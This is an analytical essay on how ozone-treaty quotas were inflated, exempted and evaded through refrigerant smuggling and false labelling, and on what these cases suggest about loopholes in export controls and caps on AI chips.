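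There are other explanations for the growth. Plants that make HCFC-22 also produce a very strong greenhouse gas, HFC-23, as a by-product, and some of them earned carbon credits for destroying it. Carbon Market Watch's *AM0001 Revision request* (2010) describes plants that cut or stopped HCFC-22 production once they reached that year's limit for credits, then resumed when the next crediting year began. The price of HCFC-22 in China fell to a record low in 2008, as one would expect if companies were making it for the credits. China was also buying a lot of air conditioners, and some of the extra HCFC-22 went into making plastics, a use that doesn't count towards the baseline. So companies may have inflated the HCFC baseline on purpose, but the figures don't prove it.

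### Three years of selling at a loss

For Chinese HFCs the evidence is much better, because the companies told reporters what they were doing.

China Chemical Reporter's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020) describes 2019 as a key year in the fight for quotas. Producers hurried to finish plants before the baseline period, adding annual capacity that year of 80,000 tonnes of HFC-32, 60,000 of HFC-125 and 30,000 of HFC-134a. They expected prices to rise once quotas arrived, as had happened with HCFCs.

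Chinese HFC producers sold as much as they could during the baseline years, because their sales would determine their quotas. Securities Times, a Chinese financial newspaper, interviewed several of them in January 2023, just after those years ended. HFC-32, an air-conditioning gas, was selling for 12,000 to 14,000 yuan a tonne and cost about 18,000 to make. Juhua, one of the largest producers, had sold 46 per cent more HFCs in 2020 than in 2019, at prices 32 per cent lower, and its profit had dropped from 899 million yuan to 95 million. Even so, factories for the three main HFCs were running at only about 45 per cent of capacity. A manager at Yonghe said the company had stopped making HFC-32 a month or two earlier because its sales had already earned it about enough quota. A source at Sanmei asked why anyone would sell at a loss in 2023, when sales no longer affected the quota.

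China's Ministry of Ecology and Environment gave the same account in the explanatory notes to its draft quota plan for 2024, writing that producers had kept the market well supplied during the baseline years to raise their quotas. The ministry also had outside auditors check every producer's figures for those years, so the production was real and producers did not need to falsify anything.

The resulting limit is loose. According to Ozone Secretariat data, China's HFC production in 2024 was 17 per cent below its baseline and its consumption was 7 per cent below. The first cut, in 2029, is to only 10 per cent below baseline. China could meet it without cutting production from its 2024 level, though consumption would have to fall by about 3 per cent. EIA's *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants* warns that the cap leaves China room to increase its emissions.

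Some of that slack has causes other than the price war. The 65 per cent HCFC supplement raises the baseline by design, and the ministry held back some of the supplement in 2024 to avoid adding to the glut. HFC-32 was also replacing HCFC-22 in new air conditioners, so sales would have grown anyway, though nobody knows by how much.

Companies rushed to sell at a loss because they expected the government to hand out quotas according to recent sales. The Protocol itself gave them no reason to do so, since it sets one limit for the whole country. The United States also based its quotas on past business, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used each company's three highest years between 2011 and 2019. The law that created the system dates from December 2020, too late for any company to raise its imports in those years. The agency also checked companies' reported imports against customs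 records. An auction would remove the incentive too, though established companies would dislike paying for quotas they used to get free.

### Revising a baseline afterwards

A country can also change its baseline after the limit takes effect by showing that its original figures were wrong. Nigeria is the largest recent case. It first reported HFC consumption of 2.6, 8.4 and 17.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for 2020, 2021 and 2022. The average was 9.5 million, and the HCFC supplement of 5.7 million brought the baseline to 15.2 million. In 2024, the first year of the limit, Nigeria consumed 24.0 million tonnes, 58 per cent more than it was allowed.

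By then Nigeria had already asked to correct the earlier figures to 13.3, 19.9 and 24.6 million tonnes. These average 19.3 million, and adding the same supplement gives a baseline of 25.0 million. The Parties adopted the change in November 2025, in *Decision XXXVII/9*. Nigeria went from 58 per cent over its limit to 4 per cent under it without reducing its imports. When the limit falls to 90 per cent of the baseline in 2029, Nigeria will be able to consume 22.5 million tonnes a year instead of 13.7 million.

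Nigeria's explanation is believable. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the customs service had no separate codes for HFCs and their blends, and import licensing began only in January 2021, so the first figures missed a lot of gas. The Implementation Committee, a group of ten Parties that reviews compliance, at first found Nigeria's evidence insufficient, but accepted the request after Nigeria sent importers' invoices covering all the changes. Nigeria had also applied before it reported its 2024 figures, although officials could presumably see the trend in imports.

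Several other countries have asked for changes. The new baselines for Morocco and Guinea in this table follow from the revised data that the Parties approved, and the one for Mali from the increase it requested:

| Country | Old baseline | 2024 consumption | New or requested baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 15,188 | 24,024 | 24,986 | Approved, now within its limit |
| Morocco | 2,135 | 2,646 | 3,024 | Approved, now within its limit |
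| Guinea | 1,827 | 1,836 | 1,799 | Approved, still slightly over for 2024 |
| Mali | 400 | 1,773 | 1,494 | Not approved by July 2026 |

*(Thousand tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.)*

Guinea raised its HFC figures for the baseline years but also admitted overstating its HCFC consumption in 2009 and 2010 by a factor of more than twenty. Because the HCFC baseline feeds into the HFC baseline, the second correction outweighed the first. Mali asked for a 273.5 per cent increase in its baseline, which would still have left it over the limit in 2024. Its only documents were signed declarations from importers, because years of conflict had made it hard to keep or collect records. The committee asked for more evidence, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026).

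The committee is stricter with some countries than with others. Armenia has asked five times for an increase of 56 per cent, and the committee has never found its evidence sufficient. At one meeting, Armenia offered an invoice for 33 tonnes of gas to support adding 249 tonnes to a single year. Tuvalu got its increase even though its importers could not produce any invoices. That is reasonable because the quantity is small. Tuvalu's new figure for 2022 is 800 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about the same as half a tonne of HFC-134a.

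Some countries ask for lower baselines. Brazil cut its figure for 2022 by 10.3 million tonnes, which lowers its baseline by 3.4 million, and Belize asked for a 67 per cent cut after finding that it had converted units wrongly. So a revision isn't evidence of cheating. Still, a country over its limit has much more reason to search old invoices for missing imports than a country under its limit has to look for imports it overcounted.

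Sometimes a baseline is too low. EIA (2025) found that 14 of the 122 developing countries with enough data had most recently consumed more HFCs than their baselines. The Parties will wait for 2026 figures before judging one of them, Saint Lucia, because the pandemic depressed its imports in the baseline years. By July 2026, Eritrea, Mozambique, Namibia, Uganda and Zambia had resolved apparent breaches of their 2024 HFC limits by correcting their data.

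### What the chemical limits leave out

The Protocol's largest exemption is for feedstock, chemicals used to make other chemicals. In 2023, 13 years after the worldwide phase-out date for CFCs, factories made 222,190 tonnes of them, about five times what China produced in 1996. Producers used 221,632 tonnes of that as feedstock, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Total production for feedstock has grown since 2015 and reached 2.16 million tonnes in 2024.

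The feedstock exemption makes sense because the factory uses up the gas, apart from leaks. It also lets a chemical company keep a plant running after the market for its product has closed. Securities Times notes that Chinese producers can use their existing HCFC plants to supply makers of fluorine plastics in unlimited quantities. More than 70 per cent of the HCFC-22 made worldwide goes to feedstock, according to EIA's *Crime and Crime Again* (2023), which warns that some of it could end up on the black market. Making the gas for feedstock is legal, but selling that gas to a refrigeration engineer is diversion, and the cylinders look identical in both cases.

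The other exemptions are far smaller. China made 109 ODP tonnes of carbon tetrachloride for laboratories in 2023, about 0.2 per cent of its old consumption baseline, and Canada was the only country with a critical-use exemption for methyl bromide in 2024, for 3.9 tonnes. Fumigating cargo against pests used about 7,700 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2023. Only four Parties still report using ozone-depleting chemicals as process agents, which aid a chemical reaction without becoming part of the product, and each of the four has its own limit.

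Trade in recycled gas was also free of limits in the early years, and smugglers soon began selling new CFCs as recycled ones.

Another exemption let developed countries go on making CFCs after their own phase-out, up to 15 per cent of their baseline, to meet the "basic domestic needs" of developing countries. This allowed countries without CFC factories to keep refrigerators running without having to build any. The United States has adjusted a similar allowance for HCFCs (Federal Register, 2009). In principle, the exported gas still counts towards the importing country's consumption. But European factories legally made CFCs under the exemption that traders shipped to Nepal and then smuggled into India, where 880 tonnes arrived between early 1999 and mid-2000.

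A country may also exceed its production limit if it stores the excess for destruction or use as feedstock in a later year, or for export to developing countries. Israel made 79.8 ODP tonnes of methyl bromide in 2024 against a limit of zero and reported that it would export the gas for use as feedstock in later years. The Secretariat keeps a running list of such cases and relies on the government's word that nobody will divert the stock.

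The Protocol gives armies no general exemption. In November 2023 an emergency order in Israel lifted import limits on HCFCs for defence and hospitals, and in 2024 the country consumed 4.33 ODP tonnes against a limit of 1.60. Israel reported the breach itself, sent a plan for returning to compliance and consumed 0.47 tonnes in 2025. In the United States, EPA gives the Defense Department its own HFC allowances out of the national total, which leaves less for other users.

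### Buying before the limit starts

Under the Protocol, gas that arrives the year before a limit begins never counts against that limit. The EU capped HFC sales from January 2015, and EIA says companies stockpiled huge amounts in 2014. They wanted the gas while they could still buy it freely. They weren't trying to earn bigger quotas, because the EU calculated the first quotas from sales in 2009 to 2012.

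Suppose a country uses 100 tonnes a year and its importers buy 200 in the last year before a limit takes effect. The limit starts at 93 tonnes a year and drops to 63 after three years. Over those three years companies can sell 379 tonnes (three lots of 93 plus the 100 in storage), although they need only 300. They enter the fourth year with 79 tonnes left, enough to cover the shortage for another two years. Until that stock runs out, a fall in recorded consumption is very weak evidence that companies are using less.

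In the EU the stocks do not seem to have lasted that long. The limit fell to 63 per cent of the baseline in 2018, and EIA reports that prices peaked at six to 13 times their original level. Stockpiling is legal unless a government forbids it, and it helps by giving repair shops time to adjust. If a government can find the existing stocks, it can make stockpiling pointless by counting them on the first day and subtracting them from later quotas.

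### Newcomers with the same owner

The EU gave out its HFC quota for free. Most went to companies that already sold HFCs, but the EU kept back about 11 per cent for newcomers so that established firms could not shut them out. If newcomers asked for more than the reserve, none could get more than an equal share in the first round of allocation.

Dividing the reserve equally among applicants rewarded anyone who applied several times. If the reserve is 10 million tonnes and 500 companies apply for as much as they can get, each receives 20,000. A trader who has registered 50 of those companies gets a million tonnes, and the other 450 applicants get less than they would have if he had applied once. As prices rose, the free quotas became valuable, and the number of quota holders grew from a few hundred in 2015 to well over a thousand by the end of the decade. Many were real businesses, but others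 had no obvious connection to refrigeration.

In 2019 the EU began treating companies with the same beneficial owner (the person who ultimately controls them) as a single applicant. Its 2024 regulation charges three euros per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent and requires newcomers to have three years' experience of trading chemicals or servicing equipment. Before 2019, someone who openly registered ten companies was exploiting the rules but not breaking them. Putting the companies in relatives' names to hide the owner is deceptive, and an ownership test will miss it if the ownership records are wrong. EIA's investigators also met illegal traders whose companies held real quotas, which presumably made their other shipments look legal.

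### Small orders and trusted buyers

The AI Diffusion Framework let each buyer order up to 1,700 H100s a year outside its country's allocation. The White House said this exemption covered most orders, especially from universities and hospitals. But that many chips cost more than $50 million at 2025 prices, so the exemption also covered large orders.

The rule had the same weakness as the EU's reserve for newcomers. Thirty buyers in one country could together have received 51,000 H100s a year, slightly more than the 50,000 the country could get through ordinary licences in three years. Thirty universities could have done this legally. It would have been fraud if the buyers were companies that belonged to one developer and hid their connection, but a customs officer looking at any single shipment would have seen nothing wrong. The Bureau of Industry and Security withdrew the Framework before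 anyone could try this.

The exemption for validated companies works more like the one for feedstock. The government stops counting because it trusts the user. But a company can switch a chip from its approved purpose to another at any time, whereas feedstock can do no harm once a chemical plant has destroyed it. The exemption therefore depends entirely on continued inspection, which the Framework required as a condition of validated status.

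### Chips just under the line

Chip companies can redesign a chip within months to fall below a rule's threshold. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of chips that had both a TPP of at least 4,800 and a connection to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia slowed the A100's connection to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the modified chip in China as the A800. It later slowed the H100's connection in the same way and sold that chip as the H800. Both modified chips calculated as fast as the originals.

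A year later the Bureau dropped the connection test and added one for performance relative to the chip's area. Nvidia then designed the H20 with a TPP of 2,368, just under one of the new thresholds of 2,400. The H20 calculates at about 15 per cent of the H100's speed but reads its memory roughly a fifth faster, which matters a great deal for running trained models. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence for the H20 as well.

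Nvidia's redesign was legal, and the company did not hide it. A threshold defines what manufacturers may sell, so it's hard to blame a company for selling it. But Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, said in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off to enable AI, she would control it the next day. Responding that quickly is difficult for an ordinary regulator and would be harder under a treaty, because governments whose companies make the chips would have to agree to every change in the threshold. A cap on a country's combined TPP would have less of this problem, since a chip with a slightly lower rating would still count for nearly as much.

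AMD's MI325X also falls just under the TPP ceiling in the January 2026 American rule on sales to China. AMD was already selling the chip before the rule, so in this case officials seem to have set the ceiling to fit the chip.

That rule caps sales to China at half of American sales, so a company can also raise this baseline by selling more at home. If Nvidia discounted H200s in the United States and sold another 100,000 of them, it could sell 50,000 more in China. This would cost Nvidia less than the Chinese refrigerant makers spent to win their quotas, because American customers would probably pay most of the chips' usual price. It would also be legal, as long as the American buyers really used the chips in the United States.

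The MIRI draft treaty requires registration at 16 H100s, so an owner could avoid it by keeping 15 in each of several buildings. The drafters chose a low threshold to make this inconvenient, but someone could still connect the groups over the internet, though they would work together more slowly.

### Buying chips ahead of a rule

Chinese companies have sought to stockpile chips ahead of restrictions, as European dealers did with refrigerants in 2014. In the summer of 2023, before the second round of American controls, the large Chinese internet companies reportedly ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia chips. Only about $1 billion was due for delivery that year, and the new rule put much of the rest in doubt. Full factories therefore help a government limit stockpiling, because chips ordered before a rule may not arrive until after it takes effect.

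A treaty that caps purchases would create the same rush on a larger scale, because companies would know about the negotiations years before the cap took effect. Stockpiled chips normally become less competitive as faster ones are released, but if the treaty also stopped sales of newer chips, the old ones would stay competitive for much longer.

Baselines set from future years would be even worse for chips than for HFCs. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips and doubles its stock each year. A baseline equal to its average year-end stock over the next three years would be about 467,000 chips, nearly five times its current stock, even without any attempt to inflate it. Large countries would gain most, because they can build data centres fastest. A baseline from a past year would avoid this but would lock in the American lead, which China would refuse. The MIRI draft avoids the problem by having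 no national baselines.

### Armies and laboratories

Governments rarely accept limits on AI that cover their armed forces. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024), the first binding treaty on AI, excludes national defence and largely exempts research on systems not yet in use. It doesn't cap computing power, but it gives an idea of the exemptions governments ask for. The MIRI draft is stricter. It would let the treaty's technical body allow exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars, under that body's oversight.

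A research exemption would weaken a compute cap more than the laboratory exemption weakens the Protocol. Laboratories need only very small amounts of carbon tetrachloride, but training an AI company's next model is also research, so the exemption could cover almost everything the cap was meant to stop. Drafters would have to limit the exemption by size, as the Protocol does for process agents, instead of by purpose.

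Military exemptions complicate inspection. When Israel's army needed more HCFCs, the gas still appeared in the import figures, so the other Parties could see by how much the country had exceeded its limit. The United States takes its army's HFCs out of the national total, and this approach would also work for chips. But it requires the government to declare how many chips its army has, and few governments would want a rival to know. If armies were exempt instead, a government could remove any cluster from the count by placing it under military command. The treaty would permit this, and inspectors would have no right to look inside.

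## How ozone quotas were evaded: false labels, fake recycling and diverted shipments

Large-scale smuggling of CFCs began in the mid-1990s, when some countries had banned production and others had not. The EU stopped making CFCs in 1995 and the United States in 1996, apart from exempt uses, while developing countries had until 2010 to stop. EIA reports that China raised its output from 4,500 tonnes in 1986 to 44,000 in 1996. Russia was supposed to stop with the other developed countries but missed the deadline. Russia still had seven CFC factories in 1996, with a combined capacity of 52,700 tonnes a year, according to the Indian magazine Down To Earth.

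There were also plenty of buyers, because about 130 million American cars still had air conditioners that ran on CFC-12, and American law let garages keep selling and using any CFC-12 already in the country. By October 1996 its price had risen twelvefold in the United States and three- or fourfold in Europe. Brack, Saunders and colleagues (2006) write in *ODS Tracking*, a study the Parties requested, that neither the Protocol's drafters nor the enforcement agencies had foreseen a black market.

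Smuggled CFC-12 was the same colourless gas that garages could buy from old legal stock, so a smuggler's main difficulty was getting it across the border. Brack and colleagues list five ways to do this: avoid the checkpoint, hide the cylinders, label them falsely, doctor the gas so that it passes a simple test, or import it for an approved purpose and then sell it for another.

### Transit fraud in Miami

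In the 1990s American dealers could import CFC-12 outside the quotas, provided they shipped it on to another country. Most of the gas in the early cases came from Russia, and EIA describes a route with several steps that looked legal. Brokers in Europe, some with offices in the Estonian port of Tallinn, bought new CFCs from Russian factories. They brought them into Britain under inward processing relief, an EU customs procedure for goods that a company will repack or process and then re-export. They declared a final destination in Latin America or the Caribbean, where CFCs were still legal. The ship called at Miami on the way, and the dealer there declared the cargo as in transit, sold it locally and filed false papers to show that it had left.

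One Florida shipping company used false manifests of this sort to bring in more than 3,000 tonnes, and its manager went to prison. EPA's *Florida Man Pleads Guilty to CFC Conspiracy* (1997) describes the same fraud by Lewis Steinberg, president of Stonehill Trading, who admitted his part in diverting CFC-12 that he should have exported. Refrigeration U.S.A., another Miami company, pleaded guilty to 129 felony counts, according to EPA's *Corporation Fined $37 Million in CFC Case* (1997). Chatterjee's *Customs Agents Crack Down On Freon Vendors* (1997) describes two small dealers who worked a dozen blocks apart, selling smuggled gas to car repair shops and refrigerator repairers.

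The departure record was the weak point. It stated that the gas had gone on to a Caribbean island, but customs usually didn't check with authorities there that it had arrived.

The Miami trade came to light because a customs officer had her car's air conditioning recharged. Grabiel and Comerford (2013), in *Enforcement Strategies for Combating the Illegal Trade in HCFCs and Methyl Bromide*, recount that she complained about the price and her mechanic told her about the new import restrictions. She was sure she had seen hundreds of CFC cylinders at the port where she worked. She looked up the shipments and found that many had no import permit.

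EPA checked whether companies with import allowances stayed within them, but it did not closely monitor total imports. Customs recorded most imports but did not know that importers needed an allowance. A company importing without an allowance therefore never came up in EPA's checks and looked normal to customs. Such companies were easy to identify once the agencies compared their records.

Some dealers began importing CFCs fraudulently before the ban. EPA reports that Joseph Vigna and a co-defendant admitted falsifying documents submitted to customs, EPA and the tax authorities to import CFC-12 between 1992 and 1994. The United States already restricted and taxed the gas by then, which was enough to make the fraud profitable.

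Smugglers also hid cylinders, but this moved much less gas. EPA's *Florida Man Pleads Guilty to CFC Smuggling* (2000) describes a motorboat that a police patrol stopped in Fort Lauderdale in May 2000 for running without navigation lights. The patrol found about ninety 30-pound cylinders in false compartments, or about 1.2 tonnes. The Florida shipping company brought about 2,500 times as much through the port with false manifests.

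### New gas sold as used

The Protocol does not count recycled gas toward its limits, because a kilogram recovered from an old freezer replaces one that a factory would otherwise make. This exemption also let smugglers label newly made gas as recycled, since nobody could tell the two apart by looking.

In 1995 the European Commission licensed a British subsidiary of an American company to import 2,000 tonnes of recycled CFCs from Russia. EIA calls the quantity unfeasible, because Russia was still making new CFCs and nobody there had a reason to recover old ones. A market analysis by the Dehon Group, which had about a third of Europe's CFC business, put all the recycling in Europe that year at 1,000 tonnes, half the amount licensed. The company did not have to forge anything to get the licence, because officials granted it without working out where so much used gas could have come from. According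 to EIA, the gas then went to Britain for inward processing and on to the American black market.

In 1995, Dutch environment inspectors found several dozen tonnes of new CFCs labelled "Regenerated". A government committee concluded that only a complete ban would work, and the Netherlands banned all imports of CFCs and halons, used or new.

A laboratory can often tell used refrigerant from new because used refrigerant picks up oil, moisture and other impurities, but a smuggler can add these to new refrigerant. In December 1995 a Spanish environmental group accused two firms of mixing water vapour into new Russian CFCs before selling them as reclaimed. This was not a court finding, though a Chinese dealer later described much the same method to EIA.

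### The wrong name on the cylinder

Taifun, a German company, bought CFC-12 and halon-1301 from a Chinese trading firm and declared the shipments to customs as R-227, a legal replacement. It told its customers they were buying recycled gas from German military stockpiles. The two stories contradicted each other, but customs officers didn't know what Taifun told its customers, and the customers presumably never saw the customs declaration.

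CFC-12 cost about $2 a kilogram in China, and Taifun could sell it in the EU as recycled gas for $35. Over three years the company imported 650 tonnes of CFCs and 365 tonnes of halons. If Taifun had earned the full price difference on every kilogram, it would have made about $21 million on the CFCs, before freight and other costs. Its director eventually received a suspended sentence and a fine worth €230,000.

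Customs officers could have caught the fraud from the paperwork if they had known that nobody in China was making R-227 at the time, but refrigerants are a tiny part of what passes through a port. Instead, a buyer in Belgium noticed Chinese markings on cylinders that were supposed to have come from the German army and had the gas tested. It was too pure to have been recycled. After the company reported this, customs officers intercepted another 150 tonnes at Rotterdam.

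HCFC-22 was an even better false label, because it was a very common refrigerant and still legal in Europe. In July 1996 customs officers at Salerno in Italy stopped about 30 tonnes of CFC-12 from Tunisia that the shippers had labelled with a brand name for HCFC-22. Inquiries showed that the buyer, a company in Turin, had received another 30 tonnes under the same label a month earlier.

After developing countries froze their CFC consumption in 1999, smugglers brought false labelling to Asia. Of 20 cylinders tested in Malaysia that were labelled HFC-134a, the usual replacement for CFC-12 in car air conditioners, only two contained it. In *Unfinished Business*, a 2001 report for EIA, Clark and Newman describe how sellers there cheated the government and also their customers, who thought they had switched to a safe refrigerant. A cylinder of HFC-134a sold for $90 and one of CFC-12 for $40, so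 dealers could charge more for CFC-12 by selling it as HFC-134a.

Some false labels contained errors that exposed the fraud. In February 2000, Malaysian customs seized 4,600 cylinders of CFC-12 that Chinese counterfeiters had marked as the product of a large American manufacturer. The labels had spelling mistakes, and the cylinders had the wrong valves.

Smugglers also disguised their cargo to pass physical inspection. In July 2003 Philippine officers opened two containers from Shanghai that the importer had declared as HCFC-22. Behind two layers of real HCFC-22 they found 2,076 cylinders of CFC-12, about 28 tonnes. In Taiwan smugglers built cylinders with a hidden compartment and put a small amount of legal gas directly under the top valve, where an inspector would take a sample. Others added nitrogen to raise the pressure inside a cylinder to match the gas on the label.

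### Over the border from Nepal

Smugglers moved CFCs between Nepal and India even though both countries could still use them, because the import taxes differed. India charged 54 per cent to protect its own producers, while Nepal charged about 5 per cent. On a shipment worth $10,000, an importer would owe $5,400 in India and about $500 in Nepal.

Nepal has no coast, so many of its imports land at Indian ports. Indian officers sealed each container of CFCs at a port such as Calcutta and let it travel to the Nepalese border without paying Indian tax. At the border they checked that the seals were intact. Nepalese officers then broke them, inspected the contents and collected Nepal's lower tax. Up to this point the importers had usually done nothing wrong. They then moved the cylinders into warehouses in border towns such as Birganj, packed them in sacks and sent them back into India at night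 in small batches, or in larger ones by tractor over more remote routes. The seals had worked as intended, but they could only show that the goods had reached Nepal, not that they stayed there.

Refrigerant dealers in India first noticed the smuggling when disposable 13.6-kilogram cylinders, which are common elsewhere but banned in India, appeared on the market. Nepal's import figures were also suspicious. The country imported more than 422 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals between January 1999 and June 2000, although it used only about 50 tonnes a year. That left roughly 350 tonnes available to smuggle, less than half of the 880 tonnes that reached India illegally in much the same period. The rest probably came by other routes, including through Bangladesh and through Indian ports where importers had filed false declarations.

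Bangladesh also shows how an inflated baseline can help smugglers. Its imports rose from 181 ODP tonnes in 1994 to 832 in 1997, the last of the three years that set its CFC limit. Clark and Newman argue that the higher baseline let the country import far more than it needed, and that the surplus was bound for the black market.

The account of the warehouses comes from EIA investigators, who watched people move and repack the cylinders at the India–Nepal border in February 2000. The seizure records come from Indian customs. Together they show how quickly the smugglers adapted. When Indian officers began to look for disposable cylinders, a factory in the Nepalese town of Biratnagar, which made water tanks and had no use for CFCs, began transferring the gas into the 105-kilogram cylinders that Indian dealers normally used. The factory received frequent deliveries of ice, which made the transfer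 easier. Smugglers took the full cylinders across the border passed off as empty until April 2000, when a tip-off led customs officers at Patna to 79 of them. After that, the smugglers sent one or two at a time by rickshaw and loaded them onto the morning bus.

### Singapore and Dubai

Much of the gas smuggled into India had passed through Dubai or Singapore. Traders use such ports partly because officials there take little interest in goods in transit, and the Protocol's reporting rules made these routes easier to use.

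The Parties agreed in 1992 that when a cargo is only transferred from one ship to another on its way, the country of origin reports an export, the country of final destination reports an import, and the country in between reports nothing. If the cargo formally enters the middle country and later leaves, that country must report both an import and an export. Officials often confuse the two cases. Brack and colleagues show that even correct reporting can hide a large amount of trade. Singapore reported consumption of 6.6 ODP tonnes of CFCs for 2004, while its trade statistics showed 2,008 tonnes of CFC-12 coming in and 2,043 tonnes going out. The treaty's formula subtracts exports from imports, so a country that handled thousands of tonnes reported almost no consumption.

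Singapore's officials told the study's researchers that they did not monitor ozone-depleting chemicals in transit and had no legal power to inspect them. At Rotterdam, dealers could move goods between containers, and even between ports, while the goods were still formally in transit. Mauritius learned that about 50 tonnes of HCFC-22 had entered and left the country in 2005 but could not find out where it went.

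According to people in the refrigerant industry whom Clark and Newman cite, some migrant workers going home from Dubai to South Asia filled a 40-foot container with CFC cylinders and declared it as personal effects, which they are allowed to take with them. The sellers often took only cash and made the customer fill and ship the container. CFCs were also smuggled from Dubai as ordinary cargo. In April 1999 customs officers at Varanasi, an inland depot in India, seized 1,100 cylinders of CFC-12 whose value the importer had understated. The packing list showed that they came from a company in Dubai. The importer had no licence and disappeared.

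In cases like this, the transit port detects nothing, and the fraud is discovered only at the destination, if at all. Belize tried to fix this by requiring a permit for each shipment through its free trade zones and authorizing customs officers to inspect the shipments.

### Undercover offers

Prosecutors had to prove their claims about the Miami dealers or get the dealers to admit them. EIA's undercover evidence instead shows what dealers said they would do for a customer.

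In 1997 EIA set up a front company and asked Chinese exporters it found suspicious to supply CFCs for the European market. The firm that had been Taifun's main supplier quickly quoted $2 a kilogram and offered fake recycling certificates. A dealer in Ningbo wanted $2.45 and said some clients asked him to "reduce purity and make R12 like recycled" so they could get an import licence. The next year EIA's investigators went to China, where another Ningbo company offered them CFC-12 labelled as HCFC-22. The company claimed to have sent an Italian buyer about six containers a year since 1995.

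A dealer may exaggerate his experience to win an order, and EIA campaigns for tighter controls, but the offers closely resemble what customs officers found independently. The gas at Salerno had the same false label offered in Ningbo, and it was also on its way to an Italian company.

In 2003 a broker in Singapore told undercover EIA investigators that smugglers were bringing new CFCs into South Africa from neighbouring countries and briefly putting them in the mines' large refrigeration machines, so that they could sell the gas to the United States as recycled. This was cleverer than adding water vapour, because the gas really had been in a machine. The conversation led American officials to refuse to license any more "recycled" CFCs from South Africa.

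EIA also reported information it had received but apparently not tested. In Pakistan, for instance, three importers were supposedly declaring full tankers of CFC-12 as partly filled, which let them exceed their quotas by up to 60 per cent.

### The licensing amendment

EIA released its 1997 findings that September in Montreal, at the meeting where the Parties adopted the amendment adding Article 4B to the Protocol. EIA's evidence may have helped, but governments already knew from the American prosecutions that the problem was serious.

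Article 4B requires each Party to license imports and exports of controlled substances, whether new, used, recycled or reclaimed. In a typical system, an importer applies for a permit before shipping and states the quantity, the countries involved and what the gas is for. Brack and colleagues point out that without a licensing system, bringing CFCs into a country was probably not illegal. The rule also closed much of the recycling loophole, since used gas now needed a licence too.

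Governments were slow to license trade in ozone-depleting substances. By August 2001, only 63 Parties had ratified the amendment that required it. By the end of 2005, 144 had a licensing system, but the Protocol did not define what one should contain. A 2005 study of nine developing countries found that only three licensed exports. China told Brack and colleagues that it was mainly up to the importing country to make sure a sale was legal. Until the mid-2000s, China recorded exports to many Indonesian companies, although Indonesia had licensed just one to import.

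The Parties had hoped that exporting and importing countries would compare their records, but by 2006 they almost never did. When researchers made the comparison, the records matched poorly. China recorded exporting 1,529 tonnes of CFCs to Indonesia in 2004, while Indonesia recorded importing 248 tonnes from China. Smuggling is an obvious explanation, but some of the mismatch must come from bad bookkeeping, because for 2001 Thailand recorded importing five times as much from China as China recorded sending.

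Nepal's cabinet approved a new import licensing system on 20 February 2001 and published the rules on 27 February. Between those dates, traders opened letters of credit, which are bank guarantees of payment, for 368 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals. The limit for the whole year was 26 tonnes. The traders then moved more than 300 tonnes to the Indian side of the border and asked the Nepalese government for a one-off permit on the grounds that the gas was already on its way.

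In 2005 the Parties urged countries that still made CFCs for developing countries to get written confirmation that the buyer's government wanted the CFCs. EU companies asked twice, usually got no answer, and then sent the shipment anyway. The United States decided not to try, because an earlier scheme of this kind had produced no replies.

Licensing also gave dealers a reason to relabel. EIA's investigators went back to China in 2005 and found that one of the Ningbo companies had changed its name and used up its export licence. Its sales manager offered to ship CFC-12 in packaging for HFC-134a, which did not then need a licence under the Protocol. "We have used this method many times," he said. The next year China cut the number of registered exporters from more than a dozen to five, all of them manufacturers, and barred trading companies from exporting.

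### Cases after licensing

When rich countries restricted HCFCs, smugglers used much the same methods again. Between 2007 and 2009 a Florida company called Kroy illegally imported about 419 tonnes of HCFC-22, declaring it sometimes as a legal substance and sometimes as returning American goods. According to EIA, Kroy also hid cylinders behind legal ones and used transit fraud. ICE, the US immigration and customs agency, reported that Harp USA admitted bringing in 1,874 cylinders with false invoices. Jorge Murrillo went to prison for his part in importing more than 300 tonnes of illegal refrigerant from China to sell on the black market, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Florida, in *Former Miami Resident Sentenced for Smuggling Illegal Refrigerant from China to U.S.*

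UNEP's *Watch out for illegal trade of HCFCs and HFCs* (2023) analyses seizures that customs services entered for an international award. It includes 50 seizures of ozone-depleting chemicals in 21 countries between 2009 and 2018. By weight, importers had declared 81 per cent of the gas as something else and had not declared the remaining 19 per cent at all. These are cases that customs officers solved and were proud of, so the proportions may be different for the gas that got through. These are some of the larger ones:

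| Where and when | What the importer declared | What was inside | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina, 2009 | HFC-134a | 15.6 tonnes of HCFC-22 | A government laboratory tested samples |
| Belarus, 2016 | A flame retardant | 15 tonnes of HCFC-141b and 5 tonnes of CFC-113 | The customs laboratory tested samples |
| Greece, 2016 | Clothing and "shop equipment" | 598 cylinders of HCFC-22 | The coast guard X-rayed the container after a warning about explosives |
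| Turkey, 2016 | HFC-410A | 1,852 cylinders of HCFC-22 behind 450 legal ones | Customs officers looked behind the front rows |
| Iran, 2017 | HFC-134a | 806 cylinders of CFC-12 beneath 144 legal ones | Customs officers unpacked the container and tested the gas |

The CFC-12 in Iran arrived seven years after the worldwide phase-out. The seizure alone does not show whether it was old stock or new illegal production.

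In the Belarusian case, investigators could not find anyone to charge. The sender was an Irish company whose officers had addresses outside Ireland, and it went into liquidation. The importer and the haulier denied any part in the fraud. Belarus halted the criminal case in 2019.

Smugglers kept using transit fraud and double-layered containers after they turned to HFCs. Selling new gas as used seems to have become much less common, probably because used gas now needed a licence too and some countries had banned CFC sales altogether.

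### Identical gas and unopened containers

Most of these frauds passed off banned gas as exempt gas that was chemically the same. Dealers could claim that their CFC-12 was used, in transit, or meant for export to a developing country. In Spain, for example, the refrigeration trade association found CFCs on the domestic market that factories had been allowed to make only for export. It could tell only from the bottles, which were non-refillable and did not meet European standards.

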